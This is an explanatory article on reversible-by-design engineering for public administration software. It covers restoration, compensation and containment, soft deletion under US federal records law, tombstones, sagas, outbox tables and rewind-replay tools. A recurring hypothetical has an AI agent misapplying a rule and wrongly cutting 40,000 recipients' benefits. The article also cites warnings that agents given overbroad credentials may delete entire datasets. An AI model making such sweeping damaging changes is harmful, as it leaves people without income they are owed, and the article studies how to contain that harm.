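# Reversible-by-design engineering for public administration software

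## What it means to undo an action in a government computer system

Reversible-by-design engineering is the practice of building software so that its operators can undo an action, correct it or limit the damage when it goes wrong. Public administration software pays pensions and food assistance, holds tax accounts and licenses, and records who is alive and who is a citizen. Engineers have worked on the problem piecemeal, mostly in response to failures, so the field is a collection of separate techniques without a single method.

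The everyday idea of "undo" comes from desktop software. Undoing an edit in a word processor is simple because the program keeps the earlier text, the writer has the right to restore it, and nobody else has read the edit in the meantime. A change in a government system often fails to meet at least one of these conditions, usually because someone else has already read it.

### How an entry becomes a payment and a letter

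A system of record is the database an agency treats as the authoritative statement of a fact, such as a person's entitlement. Other agencies may also rely on its entries, as they do with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the US federal payment to people with little income who are old, blind or disabled. Staff in the district offices of the Social Security Administration (SSA) enter information into the Supplemental Security Record, according to NCDHHS's *State Data Exchange (SDX)* (2011), a manual for benefit workers in North Carolina. SSA uses that record to make a file for the states. They receive it at least once a week and use it mainly to run their own SSI supplements and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to SSA's *National Correction Procedure* (1992). Iowa has signed an agreement to accept the file when it decides who qualifies for either,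 according to Iowa HHS's *SSI State Data Exchange* (2023).

The state's copy is a derived record, meaning that a second database holds a fact that came from SSA and a second agency uses it to make decisions. Many programs work this way. SSA's *State Agreements* lists Medicare, Medicaid, subsidized housing, food assistance (SNAP) and cash assistance (TANF) among the programs for which states use SSA data.

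The external effects come after the derived records. They are consequences outside the system, such as a payment, a letter or a pharmacist turning somebody away, and no database command can undo them.

Corrections follow the same route between agencies as the original data, often more slowly. A state that finds a discrepancy in the SSI file may report it to SSA one case at a time, which works for a clerical slip but poorly for a mass error. Such databases can contain millions of errors. Texas Border Business' *Social Security Administration Corrects Millions of Records in Major Database Cleanup* (2026) carried SSA's announcement that it had corrected nearly 15% of active records in its separate database of Social Security numbers, which holds about 390 million, and added 17 million missing dates of death. Federal and state agencies use that database to verify identities and administer benefits.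 Correcting a record at the source does not by itself reopen a decision that another agency based on the old value.

### Restoration, compensation and containment

Restoration returns stored data exactly to its earlier state. For example, a clerk enters $900 instead of $1,200 and corrects it five minutes later, before the weekly file goes out or the payment run begins, so the only trace of the mistake is a line in a log. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint about AI agents, sets three conditions for a clean undo of this kind. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The same reasoning applies to human users. An audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two, so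 an agency can know exactly what it did and still be unable to undo it.

Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer make a legitimate edit, and then restored the saved copy of the whole file. This erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A more careful procedure compared the saved copy with both later versions. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the program's edit and kept the other writer's. When they were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. These were small tests on synthetic files, with one writer at a time. Undoing an edit is presumably harder in a database that hundreds of clerks are updating at once.

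Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If an agency owed a woman $1,200 on the first of the month but paid her $900, changing the database does not change what reached her bank. The agency sends another $300, and its books then show two payments that add up to the right amount, part of it late. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of following a mistaken email with a correction and of canceling a booking for a fee. It classes a settled financial transaction as irreversible, which is too broad for a benefits agency. An agency that paid too little can usually pay more, while one that paid too much has to recover money from someone who may have spent it. Compensation can also fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. For example, arrears sent to a closed bank account do not make up for the underpayment.

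Containment limits how much an action can affect before someone can stop it. An agency about to send 10,000 letters ending people's health coverage can send 200, wait a few days for phone calls, and only then send the rest. If the letters are wrong, 9,800 households never receive one. Containment doesn't help the other 200, who need their coverage put back in the database (restoration) and a second letter (compensation).

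Zhai and colleagues give a simple argument for settling these matters at the design stage. Once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what its user now wants, and that it can only compensate for or cannot reverse at all, better planning cannot remove the loss. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it has a useful corollary. The way to reduce the loss is to change the tools beforehand, by giving each one a compensating operation, making actions reversible by default, or postponing irreversible steps. *NaSh* (2025) sketches one such change, in which every software call would return a note on whether, and until when, the caller can undo it. Where one call triggers others, the earliest deadline could govern the whole chain. For a benefit amount, that deadline might be the moment the payment file leaves the agency.

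Real actions are hard to sort into these kinds. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a draft registry of 536 tools that AI agents can call, judged that 203 of them change something, and labeled 115 of those irreversible. When Sufi rechecked a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. One reason for the difficulty is that a name such as "close tab" or "update record" isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone, since that can depend on the setting. When the testers closed a browser tab with a half-written text box and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored all of the text, but Safari restored none.

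### Recovery point and recovery time

If the live system no longer holds the earlier data, the agency has to restore it from a backup. The recovery point is how much recent data the restore loses, and the recovery time is how long the restore takes. Agencies set targets for both in advance, called the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective. According to Cal Poly Pomona's emergency planning glossary, *General Acronyms and Definitions*, the recovery point objective is often used to work out how much data staff may have to recreate. The standard reference for US federal agencies, *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), relates both measures to the maximum tolerable downtime, the longest the agency can do without the system.

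An agency that copies its database every midnight and loses a disk at five in the afternoon has a recovery point of 17 hours. If the restore takes six hours, the system is back at eleven that night, without the work entered since the last copy.

Planners usually think of these numbers in terms of an outage, which everyone notices. A wrong figure in a database doesn't stop the system, so the damage grows until somebody looks. The agency then has to find out when the error began and restore a copy from before that time. The restored software may also repeat actions it has already taken outside the system. If a payment file went out at noon and the agency restores the copy from the previous midnight, the software has no record of the payment file and may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites several papers from 2026, mostly preprints, that show restored agents repeating external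 actions in this way unless the system records which ones it has already released.

### Clerks, scripts and AI agents

The term "AI agent" has no universally agreed definition, according to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO describes a cycle in which the agent collects data, evaluates it and acts, and contrasts a chatbot that answers a question about an order with an agent that processes the return. In this section, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools with its own or borrowed credentials. When its language model produces a request to a named tool with the values filled in (set this person's benefit to this amount), ordinary software runs the request and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. The receiving system checks the credential (a password,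 key or token) and whether it permits the change, but not whether the change is sensible.

Those credentials are often too generous. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, staff of the US standards agency describe people handing agents their own logins, long-lived keys that work for whoever holds them, and access far wider than the task. They warn that an agent with broad access may delete entire datasets by accident, and that the speed and scale of agents can far surpass those of humans. (Some federal pages now write "SI agents", as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* does. An executive order of September 2026 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the legal definition stayed as it was.)

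A clerk, a script and an agent all change the eligibility database in the same way, by using a valid login to enter a valid amount. A mistake by any of them therefore raises the same questions: whether the earlier value survives, who may restore it, and who has already acted on the wrong one. The mistakes differ in number and in how easily they can be traced. A clerk who spends five minutes on each record changes 96 in an eight-hour day and would need more than 400 working days to get 40,000 wrong, and many people would have complained before then. A script can get that many wrong in minutes, but it follows a fixed rule, so its owner can run the rule again to list everyone affected. An agent may make mistakes for different reasons in different records, so listing the people affected depends on a log that shows which changes the agent made. The log can't show this if the agent shares a login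 with a person.

### A wrong cut to 40,000 people

A hypothetical benefits agency pays 1 million people $1,200 a month and uses an AI agent to update its eligibility records. One morning the AI agent begins to misapply a rule and cuts people's monthly payments to $900. It makes 5,000 of these cuts an hour for eight hours before anyone notices. By then it has cut payments to 40,000 people, 4% of the caseload.

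Part of the harm is to the data, since 40,000 amounts in the system of record are wrong, and so is any copy that went to another program that day. If the software kept the earlier amounts, staff can restore them quickly, setting aside the few records that a clerk has since changed. If the software overwrote them, the agency has only last midnight's backup. Restoring the whole database would also erase the correct changes that clerks entered that day, say 3,000 of them for deaths, births and new addresses. It is better to load the backup beside the live system and copy across only the 40,000 amounts, though this takes longer and staff have to know which amounts are wrong.

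The financial harm depends on whether staff repair the amounts before the monthly payment run. If they do, the agency has underpaid nobody. If they don't, it has paid out $12 million too little and owes arrears to all 40,000 recipients. Other programs may also have lost money. A food program that counts the benefit as income may have raised its own payment to a household whose recorded income was too low, and once the first agency corrects its figure, the food program has overpaid.

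The income cut also has effects beyond the data and the money. People have read a letter telling them that the government has cut their income by a quarter. Some have missed the rent, put off buying medicine, or spent a day on the phone. Arrears arrive after all of this and repair little of it. They do not undo an eviction filing that a landlord made on the fifth.

Containment would have reduced the harm described above. Pausing the agent after 1,000 changes would have stopped it twelve minutes in, with 1,000 people affected and $300,000 a month at stake. But such a simple limit would also block the yearly cost-of-living increase, which intentionally changes all 1 million records.

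The example goes further than what federal agencies report doing. SSA's latest inventory of its AI systems lists one agentic tool, a coding aid not yet in use, according to FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy*. The IRS is piloting an agent that reads a taxpayer's letters and builds the case file for an employee, who makes the decision, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. Leaving the decision to an employee is the obvious safeguard, but it is under strain. NIST's staff warn that people who face too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. An Agriculture Department IT official called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after cuts, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). States face federal penalties for errors in food assistance and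 are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

Better software could have spared most of the 40,000 any loss and made the repair quick for the others, but it could not have recalled a letter that someone had already opened. Which government actions can no software undo, however well the agency builds it? For the rest, how could a requirement for reversible design be made specific enough for a supplier to build to and an auditor to test?

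## Soft deletion and federal records law, from 1950

A US federal agency may destroy a record only under a records schedule, a document that states how long the agency keeps each type of record and that takes effect once the National Archives approves it. A clerk who deletes a record in a benefits system by mistake may therefore cause a breach of the law as well as a loss of data. With soft deletion, the software marks the record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data for a set period, which gives the agency time to notice the mistake.

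### Who may destroy a federal record

The rule against destroying federal records without approval predates the Federal Records Act of 1950. From 1934, agencies needed the consent of the Archivist and of Congress to destroy any record, and by 1941 they were submitting the same lists of routine papers year after year, as Perlman recounts in *General Schedules and Federal Records*. The Records Disposal Act of 1943 let an agency get approval once for a type of record it kept producing. Section 15 made the act's procedures the only lawful way to destroy a government record, as the statutes collected in the CIA's *Laws and Regulations Relating to Disposition of Federal Records* (1971) show. The U.S. Code still contains that provision, almost word for word.

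The president approved the 1950 act on September 5 of that year, according to the Society of American Archivists' *Federal Records Act*. The act added duties for the agencies themselves. Their heads must document decisions and essential transactions. Under the U.S. Code's *Safeguards*, they must also protect records against loss and tell staff about the limits on destroying them. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful removal, destruction of records* requires them to notify the Archivist when someone destroys records unlawfully. Until 2014 that section referred to defacing, altering and destroying records, terms that suit paper. Congress then added corruption, deletion and erasure.

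The regulation *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (eCFR, 2009) defines unauthorized destruction as disposing of a permanent record, a record that no schedule covers, or a temporary record whose retention period has not ended. It also covers any record that an agency must keep because of a freedom-of-information request or a lawsuit. Accidental destruction counts too. The agency must promptly report what it lost and how, along with any attempt to reconstruct the records. Penalties include fines and imprisonment.

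A schedule also limits how long agencies may keep temporary records. With a few exceptions, agencies must dispose of these records when the retention period ends, according to the eCFR's *How do agencies schedule temporary records?* Software that kept everything forever so that users could undo any action would break this rule.

### The deleted-at field, the filter and the purge

Suppose a clerk at the hypothetical benefits agency finds two records for one man and deletes the wrong one. An ordinary delete command removes the row from the table. With soft deletion, each row has an extra field, often called "deleted at", which is empty while the record is live. When the clerk presses delete, the software writes the date and time into that field, and preferably the clerk's login into another, and leaves the rest of the row unchanged.

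Every ordinary query then selects only rows whose deleted-at field is empty, so the man disappears from search screens, caseload counts and the payment run. To undo the deletion, the software empties the field, and his record reappears with the same address and payment amount. A scheduled purge job later permanently deletes any row that has stayed hidden for more than a set number of days, a period called the undo window.

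A 30-day window, though a natural choice, is too short here. If the clerk deletes the record on March 2, the job purges it on April 1, the day the man's payment fails to arrive and he first has a reason to call. An agency that pays monthly needs a window of at least one payment cycle plus some time for people to complain, say 90 days.

If a programmer leaves the filter that excludes deleted rows out of the payment run, the agency will pay people it has removed. Engineers therefore often put the filter in a view, a stored query that other programs use as if it were the table. Undoing a deletion is harder when rows are linked. Deleting a person usually also hides their bank details and dependents, and an undo should restore exactly those rows, not a dependent whom another clerk removed a week earlier. Engineers can ensure this by giving every row hidden by one action the same deletion number.

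Soft deletion also changes which step needs legal authority. A hidden row is still in the agency's custody, so on a plain reading of the regulations, the clerk who hid it has destroyed nothing. The purge job destroys the record, so it may run only when the records schedule allows.

### Tombstones in databases with several copies

Large systems often keep the same data on several machines so that one can fail without stopping the service. Suppose machines A, B and C each hold a woman's record, and C is offline when the agency deletes it. A and B remove the row. When C returns, the database compares the copies and finds a row on C that A and B lack. The copies do not show whether A and B removed the row or never received it, so the database treats it as never received and copies it back to both.

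A tombstone prevents this by marking when a row was deleted, so that the deletion reaches every copy of the data. A and B replace the row with a tombstone. Because its time is later than the time on C's row, the deletion takes precedence and C drops its row as well. Tombstones take up space and slow down searches, so the database removes them after a grace period. Apache Cassandra, an open-source database for data spread over many machines, waits ten days by default. If C has been offline for twelve days, A and B no longer have the tombstone, and the deleted row comes back. Operators prevent this by making all the copies compare their data within the grace period, and by wiping any machine that has been offline longer and refilling it from the others.

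A deleted record can do more harm by reappearing than by being lost. For example, an arrest that a court ordered an agency to expunge may turn up in a background check. Restoring a backup brings deleted records back, since last night's copy contains everything that staff deleted this morning, so the agency needs a list of deletions to apply again after each restore. If one agency sends another a weekly file that lists only changes, the recipient can't tell a deleted record from an unchanged one unless the file also lists deletions.

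### What a hidden row does not protect

The deleted-at field is part of the table, so dropping the table, which removes it entirely, also removes the field and all the hidden rows. Deleting the storage volume, the virtual disk that holds the database, removes every table and any backups on the same disk. An administrator can also bypass the application and send an ordinary delete command directly to the database, or run the purge job early. The usual protection against these losses is a write-once backup, which no account can alter or delete until its retention period ends.

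Soft deletion also doesn't preserve the old value of an overwritten field. When the AI agent in the earlier example cut 40,000 people's payments, it deleted no rows, so the software marked none as deleted, and the wrong amounts remained in the live records. Saving the old amounts requires a different design, such as a history table where the software copies each row before changing it.

Without a history table, the agency depends on its backups. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) lets an agency destroy a full backup once it has verified the second full backup after it and no longer needs the older one for system restoration. If an agency makes a full backup every night and keeps each for the minimum time, it may have no correct copy left when someone notices on Friday that an agent has been entering wrong amounts since Tuesday morning. Monday night's backup was the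 last with the right amounts, and the agency was free to destroy it after verifying Wednesday night's. The schedule allows agencies to keep backups longer, but it describes them as protection against system failure and unintentional loss of data, and an office planning for a broken disk may see no need for last week's copy.

### The settings a records officer has to fix

The records schedule limits the undo window by setting both the earliest and latest dates for purging a record. If the schedule keeps closed cases for six years, the purge job must wait six years, however short the undo window is, and the agency may not simply add 90 days afterward. The eCFR's *Implementing Disposition* (2009) allows temporary extensions when special circumstances change a record's value, but a routine undo window hardly counts as one. The agency can instead hide the record 90 days before the period ends,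 so that the window closes on the due date, or ask the National Archives to add the 90 days to the schedule.

The officer also has to decide who may purge records. The application's everyday login should be able to fill in the deleted-at field but not purge, and the purge job should run under a separate account. The same restriction has to cover the window setting, because changing it from 90 days to zero would purge every hidden record past its retention date.

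Legal holds need their own field, which the purge job checks before it removes anything, because a hold recorded only in a lawyer's email does not stop an automated purge. Holds usually cover one person or one lawsuit, but the National Archives can also withdraw permission to destroy a whole type of record, at one agency or at all of them. The software therefore also needs a way to stop the purge by record type.

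### The duty to erase

Other laws push agencies to get rid of data. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets a federal agency keep records about individuals only if they are relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires, and the records regulations apply that test to any extension of a retention period. If a court orders expungement, the agency may destroy a temporary record before its scheduled destruction date, but it must notify the National Archives if the record is permanent or unscheduled. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

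The conflict is limited for most benefit records. The European right to erasure has exceptions for data that an agency needs to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, so a pension office can generally refuse to delete the basis of a pension it is still paying. Safety copies are a bigger problem. If an expunged arrest record is hidden for 90 days before it is permanently deleted, an administrator can still read it during that time. For court orders, an agency can shorten this period to a few days, which leaves time to discover that staff have erased the record of another person with the same name, but a year's worth of backups would still contain the expunged record.

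One answer is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and keep the keys in another system. The live database, its copies on other machines and every backup then hold only encrypted text. When the agency destroys a person's key, every copy of that person's data becomes unreadable at once, even copies that nobody can alter.

Once the key is destroyed, the agency cannot undo the deletion. If staff destroy the wrong key, database backups don't help, because they hold the same encrypted text. The agency could lock the key away for seven days before destroying it, which would leave time to undo a mistake but delay the erasure by a week. Backups of the key system involve the same tradeoff on a larger scale. If the agency keeps them for a year, an erased person's records stay recoverable for a year, but if it keeps almost none, a failure of the key system could make a million people's records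 unreadable. Destroying the key also does not erase readable copies that have already left the agency, such as one in a state's Medicaid system.

Destroying a record's encryption key before the retention schedule allows disposal would presumably count as unauthorized destruction, since the agency could no longer read the record. The key system therefore needs the same schedule and hold checks as the purge job.

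### AI materials and the values an agent overwrites

FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reported an official's count of more than 3.4 million AI users across the federal government in May 2026. On August 21, Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt, output or log becomes a record because of how the agency uses it, for example if the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or builds it into an agency system. The agency may then dispose of it only under an approved schedule.

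The guidance lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting, writing up meetings and revising text. In each, the AI system produces text for a person to read, and none involves an agent that changes a system of record. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

Its tests can still be applied to the agent that cut 40,000 payments. The agency had relied on the old figure of $1,200 to decide what to pay and held it in its own system, so by the guidance's factors the figure looks like part of a federal record. The AI's involvement matters little, since the guidance treats it as secondary when an agency picks the schedule for an email or a report. The agency also cannot treat the old amount as a working file. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) lets agencies destroy intermediary records once they have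 created or updated the final one, but it excludes the system that holds the final records and any evidence of decision-making. The National Archives counts upload files waiting to enter a system as intermediary records. The agency might therefore be able to destroy the agent's file of new amounts after loading it, but this schedule does not permit it to discard the amounts the new ones replaced.

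It is less clear whether the overwriting itself was unlawful. The regulations define alteration as an unauthorized annotation, addition or deletion, and the agent had a valid login and permission to update amounts. Agencies routinely change records, and an agency's own schedule may let new values replace old ones. An agency that gives an agent write access could settle the question by stating in its schedule whether earlier amounts are part of the record and for how long. If they are, the software has to save each amount before the agent changes it.

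The agent's log has weaker protection, although staff may need it to find the 40,000 people. Under the guidance, keeping an audit trail inside an AI system does not make it a federal record, but capturing it and using it in an investigation does. That passage is about logs of employees' queries. If the same rule applied to an agent's log, the log would gain protection only after an investigation had begun, and the agency might already have deleted it. When access logs do count as records, General Records Schedule 3.2 lets agencies destroy them once business use ceases if they come from ordinary systems. Logs from systems that need "special accountability" must be kept for six years after the account closes, but agencies decide which systems those are, according to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024).

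Under the guidance, though, an agency should treat material as a federal record if it determines that it needs the material for legal or business reasons, even if no existing retention policy covers it. The guidance gives the example of an agency that requires staff to save their record-search prompts in each freedom-of-information case file. An agency could protect an agent's log of changes by making the same determination before the agent changes anything.

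## Compensating transactions and effects that leave the system, 1981 to 2003

Hiding a deleted row or saving an old amount lets an agency repair its own database, but neither helps with a payment order that has reached the bank or a letter in the mail. Database engineers met this problem early, in banking and airline reservations. Their solution builds on the transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all.

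Suppose a benefits agency raises a woman's payment by $100 and must deduct that amount from an office's remaining budget. If the computer fails between the two changes, the books no longer balance. If the two changes are made in a transaction, the database first writes the old and new values to a log. After a failure, it uses the old values to undo any unfinished work. If both changes succeed, it writes a commit record to the log, which makes them permanent.

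*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traced the idea of compensation to contract law, where two parties who have made a bad deal adjust it through further dealings. Similarly, once a transaction commits, only another transaction can alter its effects. Gray called the second one a compensating transaction and gave the example of a payment that makes up an earlier underpayment.

The database cannot simply undo a committed transaction because others may have used its results. Before the commit, it hides the changes, usually by locking the rows. Otherwise a second transaction could read changes that the database later undid, and the database would have to undo the second transaction too, which might already have committed. After the commit, the locks come off and anyone may read the new values. Davies and Bjork had proposed a ledger that would record which transactions depended on which values,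 so that a correction could reach all of them. Gray reports that the bookkeeping and the expected poor performance discouraged most people who looked at it, and that the dependency information grows exponentially. An agency that wants to know who relied on a wrong income figure has the same difficulty, and the people it is looking for work in other organizations.

### Actions that have to wait for the commit

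Gray divided the actions of a computer system into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions, such as ordinary database changes, can and must be undone by the system if the transaction fails. The third class is real actions, about which he wrote, "once done, the action cannot be undone." His examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings, and in an interview with Dr. Dobb's he added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. For a benefits agency, the usual real action is mailing a letter.

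His rule was to delay every real action until the transaction commits, so a failed transaction sends nothing. Until then, the system only records the intended action in its log. Each delayed action has a name, such as a sequence number, so the system can replay the log after a crash and discard duplicates.

This protects people when a transaction fails, but not when it succeeds with the wrong contents. When the AI agent in the earlier example cut 40,000 payments, every transaction could have committed normally.

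### Sagas

The transactions Gray knew at airlines and banks lasted a second or two. He expected others to last days or weeks, and named government as one field where this was not uncommon. Holding locks for that long would stop everyone else's work. *Saga*, in Reactive Design Patterns, explains that a shared lock is difficult and may be impossible when several organizations take part. A benefits agency, for example, cannot lock a bank's database while it waits for a form.

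Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting the long transaction into short ones, T1 to Tn, each of which commits on its own. The programmer also writes compensating transactions, C1 to Cn, one for each step. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, gave the model a formal definition, under which the steps of one saga can interleave in any way with the steps of others. (Zhai and colleagues later used sagas as a model for classifying what AI agents do.)

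If step k fails, the database removes the uncommitted work of Tk. The software then compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, as Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?* describes. The full sequence is T1, T2, ..., Tk−1, Ck−1, ..., C2, C1. Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a payment instruction contains an award number, so the agency should cancel the instruction before the award.

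A benefit award of $1,200 a month might have these four steps:

| Step | Compensation | What the compensation cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| T1: enter the award in the system of record | C1: cancel the award | Copies that other programs took in the meantime |
| T2: instruct the bank to pay | C2: cancel the instruction | Money the bank has already paid out |
| T3: mail the award letter | C3: mail a second letter | Anything the woman did after reading the first one |
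| T4: tell the housing agency about her new income | C4: send a correction | A rent decision based on the award |

Suppose the housing agency rejects the message at T4 because the identity number belongs to another woman with the same name. Since T4 failed, C4 is unnecessary, and the software runs C3, C2 and C1. Canceling the award works, and so does canceling the bank instruction if the bank has not acted on it, though payment systems have their own rules about when a sender loses the right to cancel. The second letter is only an apology, because the woman has already read that she will receive $1,200 a month and may have signed a lease because of it.

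Reordering the steps avoids most of this. Steps that may fail because the facts are wrong should come early, and steps the agency can only apologize for should come last. If the agency informs the housing agency before it contacts the bank or the woman, the rejection only requires it to cancel an award she never heard about. If the bank then rejects her account number, there is little reason to undo the earlier steps, because the award is right. The software can pause the saga, ask her for the correct number and go forward.

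Sagas also give up some of the isolation of an ordinary transaction. Other programs can see the award as soon as T1 commits, although the agency may still cancel it. If the agency sends its weekly file to other agencies on Wednesday and the saga fails on Thursday, C1 corrects the agency's own record but not the copies it sent. A simple defense is to mark the award as pending until the last step finishes and leave pending awards out of outgoing files.

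Compensation needs care even inside the agency's own database. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* points out that a compensating transaction undoes the meaning of a step but does not necessarily return the database to its original state. Suppose one step adds a $300 supplement to a man's $900 benefit, and a clerk then deducts $50 to recover an old debt, leaving $1,150. Restoring the original $900 would wipe out the clerk's deduction, while subtracting $300 gives the correct $850. Gray described this method for additions and subtractions, and noted that nobody knew how far it could extend. It fails for a cost-of-living increase. If a 3% increase turns $1,200 into $1,236, subtracting the $300 supplement leaves $936, but the man should receive 3% more than $900, which is $927. The compensation here has to recalculate the benefit from the facts.

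Compensations can also fail, and leaving a saga partly compensated is worse than completing it slowly. Gray suggested that each step should return the name and details of its compensation as it runs, so that a log always lists what remains to be undone. If all else fails, he wrote, the compensation might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". A benefits agency should expect to send this message often and needs staff to receive it.

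### Output commit, the outbox and the idempotency key

Software restored from a saved copy may repeat a payment, as in the earlier example of the noon payment file, because the copy has no record of the first one. Engineers call this the output commit problem. A system that may roll back has to hold each output until it has safely stored the state that produced it. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) reports that log-based recovery systems forbid any rollback past an output that has already left the system.

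In an ordinary database, the usual solution is an outbox table. When the software enters an award, the same transaction writes the message for the bank into the outbox, so the database stores both or neither. A separate program reads the outbox every few seconds, sends each message and marks it as sent. Without the outbox, the software would have to update the database and contact the bank separately, and a crash between the two steps would leave either an unpaid award or a payment with no recorded award.

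The sending program can still crash after it sends a message but before it marks the row. On restart, it finds the row unmarked and sends the message again. Each message therefore carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. The bank's system records the keys it has processed. When a key arrives again, the system returns the earlier result without making another payment. Gray's sequence numbers are an early version of this technique.

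How the agency generates the keys matters most after a restore. If the keys come from a counter, the restore also sets the counter back. The software may then give a new payment a number that the bank has already processed, and the bank will discard a payment it should have made. If the keys are random, the restored software generates new ones for payments it has already sent, and the bank makes those payments twice.

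A safer key describes the payment, for example "award 5521, October 2026, regular payment". The software will build the same key however many times the agency restores the system from a backup. If the key left out the word "regular", arrears for October would have the same key as the monthly payment, and the bank would discard them as duplicates. The bank also has to keep its list of keys at least as far back as the oldest backup the agency might restore. A printing contractor can check keys too, but once letters have been delivered, a person who receives two has to work out which one counts.

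The outbox also makes it easy to add a short hold. Each row gets a "send after" time, and staff can cancel the message until then. In the earlier example, the agent made 5,000 cuts an hour for eight hours before anyone noticed. If each cut produced a letter, 30,000 letters would have left by then under a two-hour hold. With a 24-hour hold, staff could have canceled all 40,000.

A hold delays correct messages as much as wrong ones, which is hard on somebody waiting for an emergency payment. The agency can set the hold by type of action, so that an award goes out at once and a cut waits a day, but some wrong awards will then reach people before anyone can stop them.

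### Rewind, repair and replay

Compensation deals with one action at a time. Brown and Patterson, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, built a tool that returned a whole email server to an earlier state, so they had to decide what to do about mail that people had already read. They wanted to help the people who run servers. According to studies they cite, operator error causes roughly 20% to 50% of system outages.

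Their program sat between the users and the mail server and logged each request before passing it on. Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter at noon and discovers at five that it has been discarding real mail. She rewinds the server's entire storage, including the operating system, to a copy from before noon and repairs the filter. The program then replays the afternoon's requests through the repaired server, which delivers the lost mail. Restoring an ordinary backup would have fixed the filter but lost the afternoon's requests. The replay works because the log records what users asked for ("delete this message"), not what the faulty server did.

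The tool's overhead was modest. In a test that simulated 10,000 users at peak load, it added between 62 milliseconds, for an empty delivery session, and 484 milliseconds, for the median session of a user reading mail. The log needed about 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of logs for all 10,000. The 0.45-gigabyte figure is an estimate that excludes junk data from a software bug, which had more than doubled the log.

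Recovery was slower. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes on average. The storage device's own restore command took eight seconds, but it destroyed every later copy, so the operator could not have reversed the rewind. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the requests had first arrived, so a full day of peak traffic would take more than 18 hours to replay. Brown and Patterson attributed the slow replay to logging in to the server again for every request, an overhead that a better design could reduce.

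Some replayed results differed from what users had already seen. The tool stored a fingerprint of everything it showed them and compared it with the result of the replay. If a message that a user had read was missing or different, the tool put an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox. It ignored mail that appeared for the first time, since that was usually the purpose of the repair. If a user had deleted a message after reading a version that the repair changed, the tool could cancel the deletion, tell the user and leave the decision to them.

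Mail that the server had wrongly rejected was harder to handle. Once the sender has received a final failure notice, the tool must not deliver the message during replay, because the sender may have phoned instead or sent the message to someone else. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final notice, typically by four hours, and told the sender at once that delivery had failed and that the server would keep trying. An operator who found the mistake within that time could fix it without the sender having to do anything.

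They had not yet tested the tool on operators. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) tested it with human participants and reported that it benefited dependability but that some of its behavior needed improvement.

A benefits agency could treat the 40,000 cuts in the same way. It would rewind the eligibility records to the morning, stop the agent and replay the 3,000 correct changes that clerks made during the day. A clerk's entry that a recipient died on March 3 replays well because it states a fact, and the software works out the consequence. The agent's request to set a person's benefit to $900 already contains the wrong amount, so staff would have to remove the agent's requests from the log first to avoid repeating the cuts. The log would be far more useful if the agent could only report facts, such as a change in income, and the agency's software calculated the benefit. This would also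 give the agent fewer ways to get the rule wrong.

### Effects that survive a technical undo

Sending an apology is enough when a mistake at worst confuses the reader. Government actions do more damage, and five kinds of effect remain after the agency has corrected its data: disclosure, reliance by third parties, time without income or status, physical acts, and notices that people have received. One mistake can easily cause several of these.

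Disclosure is the clearest example of an effect that cannot be undone. Suppose a child support office mails a father a form showing the mother's new address, which a court had ordered the office to keep secret because he had been violent. He still knows the address after the office corrects the form, but the office can warn her within the hour, help her move and ask the court for a protective order. How much an agency can do depends on what it disclosed. Opening a new bank account makes the old number useless at little cost, but changing an address means the family has to move, and a medical diagnosis cannot be changed. Without a log of who received the data, the agency doesn't know whom to warn.

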